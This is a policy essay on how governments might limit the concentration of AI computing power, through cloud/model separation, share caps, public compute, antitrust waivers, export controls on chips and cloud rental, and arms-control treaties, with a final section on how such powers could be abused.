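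A law separating cloud businesses from model developers would change who controls the use of chips much more than who owns them. If Google had to sell DeepMind, DeepMind would rent its compute, as Anthropic does, and Google would still own a quarter of the world's compute. The same law could force Meta to sell either its models or its data centres. It would also prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from building their own data centres, which is one way for developers to stop depending on cloud companies.

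Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, released a proposal of this kind in October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would also ban cross-ownership of shares and exclusive bundling, which would close the loophole that the railways used. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter approved by Congress, and every charter would need renewal after ten years.

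The proposal was still a framework in late November and did not define an "AI company". Its charters would also give Congress broad discretion over who may compete. Jayapal's earlier bill to separate dominant online platforms from businesses that created conflicts of interest passed the House Judiciary Committee in 2021 but never became law.

### Equal terms for every customer

A government could instead let Google keep both its cloud business and DeepMind but require it to treat outside developers no worse than its own. Railways and telephone companies have long had such duties, often with published prices that applied to everyone.

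Without a new statute, US antitrust law can do little to limit the concentration of computing power. Courts have sometimes made a monopolist share an "essential facility" that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing could discourage companies from building such facilities, and it declined to endorse the doctrine. In 2009 it rejected a claim by internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. Because AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply them, it did not have to offer a price that let them compete.

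A statute could require cloud companies to share chips fairly with outside developers, but a shortage would make that duty hard to enforce. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips to allocate. Its own laboratory asks for 150,000, and an outside developer asks for 50,000. If the company divides the chips in proportion to the requests, the laboratory gets 75,000 and the outside developer gets 25,000. The laboratory can get more just by asking for more, so a regulator would have to judge how many chips each really needs.

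Equal prices would not solve this either. If Google charged DeepMind and Anthropic the same high price, Anthropic would bear a real cost, while DeepMind's payments would stay inside Google. A regulator could set the price, as many do for electricity, but setting it too low would discourage new construction. Even at a fair price, OpenAI and Anthropic could afford far more chips than a small developer.

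European regulators have so far focused on making it easier to switch cloud providers. In July 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", the designation that allowed the CMA to impose rules on Google search. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the obligations of the Digital Markets Act, and planned to decide within about a year.

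The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers leave. From January 2027 they may not charge for switching. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare such rules to the right to keep a telephone number when changing provider. The rules should help ordinary businesses a good deal, but switching is harder for a frontier developer, which can move only if another company has hundreds of thousands of unreserved chips.

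### How share caps have worked

American law sometimes limits one company's share of an industry. For example, no one may own television stations that together reach more than 39% of US households with a television. This limit is meant to protect local programming, competition and a variety of viewpoints, so it is the closest precedent for a cap motivated by concern about political power.

The calculation counts every household in a station's area, even if hardly anyone watches the station. A station in the New York area therefore counts as reaching about 6% of the national total, and a second station in the same area adds nothing. UHF stations count as reaching only half the households in their area because their analogue signals used to be weaker. That reason no longer applied after the United States switched to digital television in 2009. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) abolished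 the discount in 2016 but restored it a year later.

Congress and the FCC have also relaxed the limit to accommodate the companies it covers. It stood at 35% until 2003, when the FCC tried to raise it to 45%. Congress settled on 39%, just enough for the owners of CBS and Fox to keep all their stations. In 2025 the largest station owner, Nexstar, agreed to buy its competitor Tegna, which would give it stations reaching about 80% of households, or more than 54% after the discount. The FCC waived the limit in March 2026, and several states sued under antitrust law to stop the deal.

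US banking law has two 10% limits on acquisitions. Since 1994, a bank generally may not buy a bank in another state if it would then hold more than 10% of all US deposits. Congress wanted to let banks expand nationally without allowing a few of them to dominate the system. After the financial crisis, Congress added a limit based on liabilities, roughly what a company owes, so that one failure would be less likely to bring down other companies. A financial company may not make an acquisition that would take it above 10% of the liabilities of all financial companies. For foreign companies, only their American operations count.

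Neither banking limit stops a company from growing without acquisitions. JPMorgan Chase passed 10% of deposits by attracting customers, and the law did not make it shrink. The limit barred it from buying a healthy bank, but failing banks are exempt, and in May 2023 regulators sold it First Republic. The largest banks have since avoided mergers big enough to test the limit on liabilities. The limits have therefore restricted takeovers fairly well without keeping every bank below 10%.

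A compute cap copied from banking would do very little, because it would restrict only acquisitions, and the leading companies grow by buying chips rather than competitors. Google could keep its quarter of the world's compute and add to it indefinitely. A limit on total holdings, as in broadcasting, would be much stronger, though Google would still be well below broadcasting's 39% limit. Banks must also report their deposits to regulators, while owners of AI chips file no such reports.

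### Adding public compute

Governments could lower the largest companies' shares by building more compute themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a "public option", like a public library or swimming pool that exists alongside private ones. It would give researchers and small companies an alternative if private clouds charged too much or refused to serve them. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own as a cooperative.

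The European Union has gone furthest in providing public computing power. By October 2025, EuroHPC, which runs supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, had selected 19 "AI Factories", centres that offer computing time and technical help to researchers and businesses. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 70 times as much computing power as JUPITER has, and Google owned about 200 times as much.

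The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip were as powerful as 2.3 H100s, about the rating of Nvidia's B200, the five sites would hold the equivalent of 1.15 million H100s, two-thirds of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But if the world's compute kept tripling every year, they would hold less than 1% of it by the end of 2027.

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by private companies. The task force that designed it had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute every 19 days in 2026. Vipra and Myers West write that the resource would probably have to rent from the large cloud companies, in which case it would widen access without reducing anyone's share.

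Public compute would have to be much larger to change the market. The five hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. To reduce their share from 71% to 60%, governments would have had to add nearly 3.7 million, or about 150 supercomputers like JUPITER. If chips were so scarce that every public purchase took one from a hyperscaler, 2.2 million would have been enough. In both cases, Nvidia would have made most of the sales.

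Such a programme would cost many tens of billions of dollars. The present schemes make more sense as support for research, since a university team that needs 100 chips gains a lot from access to 24,000.

### Does the market need fixing?

Large companies can argue that their size makes AI cheaper. They spread the cost of chip design and data centres over many customers, and engineers who work on chips, clouds and models together can design each to suit the others. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that they don't know how large these benefits are. Cable companies made similar claims when regulators considered opening their networks to other internet providers, and it was hard to separate real engineering benefits from the companies' interest in keeping competitors out. The savings do not obviously require a quarter of the world's compute, since Anthropic ran the main stage of training Mythos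 on a small part of its own capacity.

The market for models also looks competitive. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A leader that loses its place so often has limited power over customers, and regulation could do more harm than good. But these changes are weak evidence about competition in clouds and chips. The same few companies can collect rent from the leading developers whichever model is ahead, and Nvidia and TSMC sell to most of them. The evidence therefore supports leaving models alone more than it supports leaving clouds or chips alone.

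Modern American antitrust law deals with markets, which is a harder problem for people worried about political power. A monopoly gained through a better product is legal, and a company can have great political influence without a monopoly in anything. Google could own a quarter of the world's compute, compete honestly and break no antitrust law. Congress would have to pass a law limiting size itself, as it did for television.

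More competition could also intensify the race to release powerful models. Vipra and Myers West believe separating compute providers from model developers would ease this race, because companies that sell both rush out products to protect their cloud businesses. That seems too hopeful, since OpenAI and Anthropic race without owning large clouds, and DeepMind would still have to keep up with them if it were split from Google.

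### The request for an antitrust waiver

Competition law may also stop developers from jointly slowing AI development. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors, according to The Indian Express (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

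Antitrust law could stop AI labs from agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Good motives may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An existing law gives registered research ventures some protection, but the law firm considers it only partial. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

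Sharing information about threats carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow development. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could normally exchange technical details of cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this does not settle whether developers may agree on how fast to improve their models or when to release them. Competitors who are warned about a dangerous flaw can still decide for themselves what to do, whereas an agreement to delay every new model until March would take that decision away and could also raise prices or protect the leading developer.

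The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for everyone. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any leading developer with a specific concern.

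Developers also disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. OpenAI had lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, yet its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that those talks had been going on for several weeks. The talks appear to have concerned safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

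A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, is much narrower. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support such legislation because companies may avoid even legitimate cooperation if they are unsure what the law allows. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but further negotiations remained, so it was uncertain whether the final law would include it.

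Official guidance has wider support than an antitrust exemption. The most common view among the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that Congress should not create an exemption but the agencies should explain what they would permit. The Chamber is a business lobby and quoted only a small group, though former heads of both antitrust agencies agree that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. The Justice Department can already review a proposed collaboration and state in a letter whether it intends to sue. A favorable letter could reassure companies that want to test models together, but it would not bind a court or prevent competitors and customers from suing.

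Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself. Developers that slow down because a statute requires it have not made an agreement with one another, so they would need no waiver. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would still apply if the statute cost new developers more than established ones.

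## How can one state limit another's computing power?

If Congress made American developers slow down, developers in other countries could carry on. A government has less power over computing abroad, where it usually cannot inspect or fine companies. It can block chip sales to them or negotiate limits that apply to both sides. The United States has mostly relied on blocking sales, and China has been the main target since 2022. For a few months in 2025, it also planned numerical limits on chip sales to most of the world.

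### How export controls work

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping a listed product to certain places or customers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China, as have some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. BIS also announces how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse a licence, while under "case-by-case" review they can decide either way.

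Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the controls have to reach beyond American territory. The United States claims authority over advanced chips from foreign factories that use American technology, which all the leading factories do. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the controls also cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which need a licence wherever they operate.

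Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, which is a large part of why Huawei produces far less compute than Nvidia.

Export controls limit how much computing power a rival can add, but they don't affect the chips it already has. This is still a severe limit when the world's stock of compute is growing fast. If that stock triples in a year and one country adds nothing, its share falls by two-thirds.

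Chip designers can also design around a fixed technical limit. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, with connections between chips slowed to just below the limit. BIS extended the controls to the H800 a year later. By then the Chinese developer DeepSeek had the H800s it used to train its V3 model.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a far broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. The administration argued that the most capable models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that every export carried some risk of theft or diversion to China. But it also wanted other countries to share the benefits of AI, so it rationed exports instead of banning them.

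Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to Allied rationing in the First World War. Eighteen allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy nothing. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), would get an allowance:

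| Buyer outside the allied group | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One customer placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 |
| A whole country, for buyers without special approval | 790 million TPP in total for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| One approved local company, in one country | 5,064 million TPP by the end of 2026 | 320,000 |

Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they had to keep at least 75% of their chips in the allied group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. The rule's text, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, used total processing performance (TPP) to measure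 the 25% that could leave the allied group. It also counted chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries, so a company could not escape the limit by moving chips to an affiliate.

These percentages limited where a company could put its chips, not how many it could have. Google, with the equivalent of 5 million H100s, could have placed 350,000 in India, seven times the total allowed to all Indian buyers without special approval. A cloud company that doubled its number of chips would have doubled the number it could place in India. The rule would have spread data centres around the world while leaving American companies in charge of many of them.

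The Biden administration's export controls on AI chips and models drew objections from industry and the European Commission. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that Nvidia's Ned Finkle said they "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", and that a trade association warned they would discourage other countries from using American technology. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but the European Commission also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the allied group.

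The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. The older controls on China stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The allowances never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

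Individual deals took their place. Mondaq (2026) describes the administration's May 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which allow large exports under strict security and reporting conditions. The UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about ten times the basic allowance it would have had over three years under the Diffusion Rule. A deal can suit a country's circumstances better than a formula, but it also gives officials more room for favouritism.

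### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The next month, BIS (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it stayed off limits.

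The rule required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and the chips to be independently tested in the United States (BIS, 2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) lists two further conditions, a 25% tariff and a 50% limit on volume, which BIS measured against sales of the same chip to American customers. Nvidia could therefore sell one H200 in China for every two sold in the United States. This was a kind of share cap, but it covered only one product and would tighten automatically as American buyers moved on to newer chips.

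Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lose orders it needs to improve its own chips. But the sales would also add to China's computing power. By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. If all were H200s, they would nearly double the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to a little over 1 million H100s.

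None of them had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and in 2025 it had already told some of them to stop ordering certain Nvidia products. So the sales have not yet tested either argument.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, because the cloud company shipped nothing to its customer. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

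Since a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, less than half the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. A data centre that already rents out more than this has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

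The licence is for the hardware, but the duty depends on who uses it, so sellers have to investigate their customers' customers. If a data centre won't disclose enough about who rents its chips, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt. The rule also covers a non-Chinese intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It continues to apply after delivery, so a European data centre that bought its chips for local businesses would need permission before it switched a large number of them to a Chinese developer.

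Splitting chips among buildings that work together doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data as a unified whole. But the rule counts what each data centre or linked group supplies, not everything a customer rents. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected cloud companies, 14,000 in all, without any of those cloud companies needing a licence. The sites might count as linked if the customer connected them for one training run, but there would be no reason to count them that way if each served different users.

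The limit leaves room for good models but makes it hard to train the largest ones on time rented from a single provider. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a data centre at the limit, with 758 H100s, would take about seven and a half months to do as much computation as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, and nearly seven years to match GPT-5's estimated training compute.

Data centres used only for a "commercial recommender system" are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule defines this as a tool that only ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, and it excludes systems that generate anything new. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives online shops and social media as examples. A Chinese company could therefore rent any number of chips to choose the videos people see, even though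 a feed can influence the public more than most chatbots do. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to slow China's work on advanced AI, but it would make much less sense in a rule about political influence. It also depends on someone checking that the chips never do other work.

A larger gap is that the new control does not, by its terms, cover chips installed in the United States, because they have never left the country. A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia.

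The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law lets BIS regulate a computing service, because BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would plainly have given it that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS now says a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company was the main user of its computing capacity. That would surprise many companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice.

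### What Congress and the president may add

Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would make it permanently illegal to sell top-end chips to China or to let Chinese companies use them remotely. A president could not then reverse the policy by changing a regulation, as happened with the H200. The Chip Security Act would make BIS require location tracking for exported chips, which would help against smuggling.

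Both bills passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with large majorities, and the Senate added versions of them to its annual defence bill, but neither was law at the start of December 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The chip industry is resisting the tracking requirement. Its main American trade association, SIA (2026), calls the proposed mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and fears that foreign buyers would lose trust in American chips.

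President Trump has threatened a cruder measure, a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. He made the threat four days after BIS released the rental rule, according to Gulf News, and said "China will take all of them." He gave no rate or date, and a new tax would normally need an act of Congress. The tax would also conflict with BIS's judgement in the Diffusion Rule that American developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. Countries that rely on American companies for their data centres would lose the most.

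### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls have almost certainly left Chinese companies with fewer chips than they would otherwise have had. Chinese companies have rented capacity across Southeast Asia, and smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips into China. Both would have been unlikely if legal supply had met demand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

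It is hard to say how much restrictions on China's purchases have reduced its computing power. China's share of new AI capacity has fallen steeply since 2022, but American spending on data centres rose so much over the same years that the share would have fallen even without the restrictions.

The controls seem to have had a smaller effect on Chinese models. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by months rather than years, though distillation from American models may partly explain why the gap is so small. Comparing models also leaves out part of the harm, because a developer short of chips can serve fewer customers however good its model is. I expect the controls to matter more if AI research comes to depend on running millions of agents.

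One drawback of controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers. Huawei also got around them for a time. It obtained more than 2 million chip dies from TSMC through an intermediary, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The November rule therefore also tightens checks on who designed the chips that a foreign factory makes.

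China can also retaliate, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment and many weapons need. In October 2025, just after the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese subsidiaries, China announced controls on rare earths that copied the American claim to authority over foreign products. Both countries suspended their new rules the following month as part of a trade truce. The United States can no longer assume that it alone will decide how tight its controls are.

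### Countries with little compute

Most countries have no dispute with the United States and have very few AI chips. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only about one country in six had data centres built for AI. For the others, export limits concentrate control further, because a few American companies already own the chips and the American government then decides who else may buy them.

The November rule gives them some grounds for complaint. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that Google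 does not need to build in the same town. American companies may well be less likely to divert their chips, but the rule still favours the largest holders.

For the poorest countries, price matters much more than licences. Few of them would have come close to the Diffusion Rule's allowance of 50,000 chips. The allowance would have mattered to countries such as India, Malaysia and the UAE, which had the money or the customers to build large data centres.

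India's government subsidises time on about 38,000 chips, which private companies own and rent to researchers and startups for less than a dollar an hour. Those chips could have used up three-quarters of India's basic allowance under the Diffusion Rule, but they provide less than 0.2% of the world's compute. The scheme helps Indian developers train models in Indian languages, but India still depends on the United States because most of the chips are American and future ones could need American permission.

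The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, has suggested a coalition of democracies. If the United States joined, the coalition might resemble the Diffusion Rule's allied group, with more say for the other members. If it didn't, the members would have little compute but could bargain with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, mirrors from Germany, memory from South Korea and, if Taiwan took part, nearly all the leading chips. They would struggle to make a credible threat to withhold these, because ASML's best machines contain light sources from California, so the United States could retaliate, and Taiwan depends on American military support.

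Researchers at Oxford have proposed that countries develop advanced AI jointly instead of each running a small national project. Europe's existing computers might be enough to train a model. At the speeds assumed above, Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in about a week and that of GPT-5 in under three months, if it did nothing else. The partners would need far more compute for the experiments before training and for serving the public afterwards. They would also have to agree on who hired the researchers, who hosted the chips and who could use the result. Even so, they would have a model they could still use if an American company or president cut them off.

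### Could rivals agree on limits?

Rivals have limited each other's weapons by treaty before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could barely afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they and two smaller naval powers agreed to fix the total tonnage of their battleships and similar large warships:

| Country | Total tonnage | Ratio |
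|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

To apply these numbers, negotiators had to define a ship's "standard" displacement, which left out fuel, so that everyone weighed ships the same way. They also had to decide which ships each navy would scrap and when it could replace the rest. Japan wanted a fleet 70% the size of America's but accepted 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60%. Inspectors were hardly necessary, because a battleship took years to build and nobody could hide one.

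The limits on battleships held for about 14 years. But the treaty capped only the size of each cruiser, not the total, so the navies competed to build cruisers of exactly that size. A second treaty in 1930 added limits on the total. Some governments understated their ships' weight. Many Japanese officers resented a permanently smaller fleet, and they gained the upper hand as Japan turned to conquest in China. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

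A treaty on compute could measure it in TPP or H100e, as naval treaties measured fleets in tonnage, but the ratio would be much harder to agree on. American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies together, and China would surely reject a treaty that made this gap permanent. Applying the five-to-three ratio that Japan resented would mean either letting China acquire more than seven million additional H100e or making the five American companies give up nearly 90% of theirs. The governments that signed the naval treaties also owned their navies, whereas the US government would first need a domestic law that let it limit what Google or Microsoft may own.

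Chips also change faster than ships did. The 1922 treaty set a battleship's service life at 20 years, whereas a new generation of chips arrives every year or two. The treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other navies time to react. The world's compute is tripling annually, so it could grow ninefold in that time, and a country that had secretly stored chips could install them within months. Large data centres are as visible as shipyards, but satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so a treaty would need inspectors. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips for inference, recommender systems or ordinary graphics, because states could build up whatever the treaty left out, as they did with cruisers after 1922.

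The MIRI draft would give every country the same limit on the size of a training run, which avoids the argument over ratios. Neither side would have to formally accept a lower rank, though the United States would still have far more chips for other uses.

Japan accepted its smaller fleet in 1922 because it got something in return. China might similarly accept inspectors if the United States relaxed its export controls. If so, those controls would be more valuable in a negotiation than as a permanent policy. A president can offer to change a regulation, but if Congress writes the ban into law, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, American negotiators could only promise to ask Congress to repeal it.

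## Could governments abuse the power to limit computing?

Officials would have to enforce a limit on chips. If a company needed their permission to grow beyond a certain size, they would gain some of the power that the limit took from the company. Unlike the five hyperscalers, which compete with one another, a licensing office would have no competitor, and the head of government would usually choose who runs it.

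American officials already license chip exports, and in 2026 they also used export and procurement law against an AI developer. Their conduct is the best available evidence of how they might use a power over domestic computing.

### How a permit system could go wrong

Sastry and colleagues, who explain why compute is easier to govern than code, also warn that governments could use it to violate civil liberties and protect the powerful. One way they could do this is through surveillance. To check whether anyone has broken a limit on training, an inspector has to find out who is using the chips and roughly what for, so cloud companies would have to report on their customers. Those customers might include a newspaper searching leaked documents or an opposition party planning its campaign.

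The threshold determines how many people this would expose. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a reporting duty at that level would affect only large companies. MIRI's limit of 16 H100e would apply to anyone with about $500,000 worth of chips. Future chips might make it possible to prove that a job complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it, but that technology still needs research.

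Large companies could also turn the rules to their advantage. A cap makes permits scarce, so a company that has one can charge more than it could in an open market and has good reason to spend some of the extra profit on keeping newcomers out. Officials may also come to rely on that company for technical advice. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees.

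If every large training run needed approval, or if chips had a remote off switch, a single office could stop AI work across the country, and so could a hacker who broke into its systems. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest runs, much as unlocking nuclear weapons takes more than one person. No official could then act alone, but each party could veto runs for its own ends.

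### Nvidia's export licences

Nvidia's business in China depends on the president's goodwill. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. It let sales resume in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Washington. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that President Trump said in July he had considered breaking up Nvidia but changed his mind when he learned that competitors would need years to catch up.

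In December 2025 Huang met Trump to discuss export controls, and about a week later Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 (Sofokleous10, *Nvidia*, 2025). On the day of the announcement, the Justice Department revealed charges against two men accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). The timing of the meeting does not prove that lobbying caused the approval. The administration's main public reason both times was that it wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology.

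The government would also collect 25% of the revenue from H200 sales. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026. If they had all sold for $30,000 each, sales would have totalled about $26 billion and the government's share would have been $6.6 billion. This arrangement gives an administration a financial reason to approve more licences, whatever the risk to security.

The approvals went to about two dozen Chinese companies, some tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues describe. The public learned how many chips were involved only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records.

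### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment for data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspected that some of the chips were going to China. According to the official account in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

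The New York Times reported a more troubling series of events. According to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, Nvidia's general counsel asked the officials investigating Megaspeed for a meeting in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised him to contact them. They refused, and some worried about Nvidia's influence. Kessler told them to follow the rules. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case. There is no evidence that Kessler told anyone to share information or change a finding, and nobody has established that Nvidia's request led to the handover. Megaspeed denies making illegal transfers.

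For licensing, the more relevant question is why Megaspeed could keep buying American technology for so long. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reports that other agencies proposed putting it on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for American goods, but Commerce did not act. A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission (Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Commerce finally listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal.

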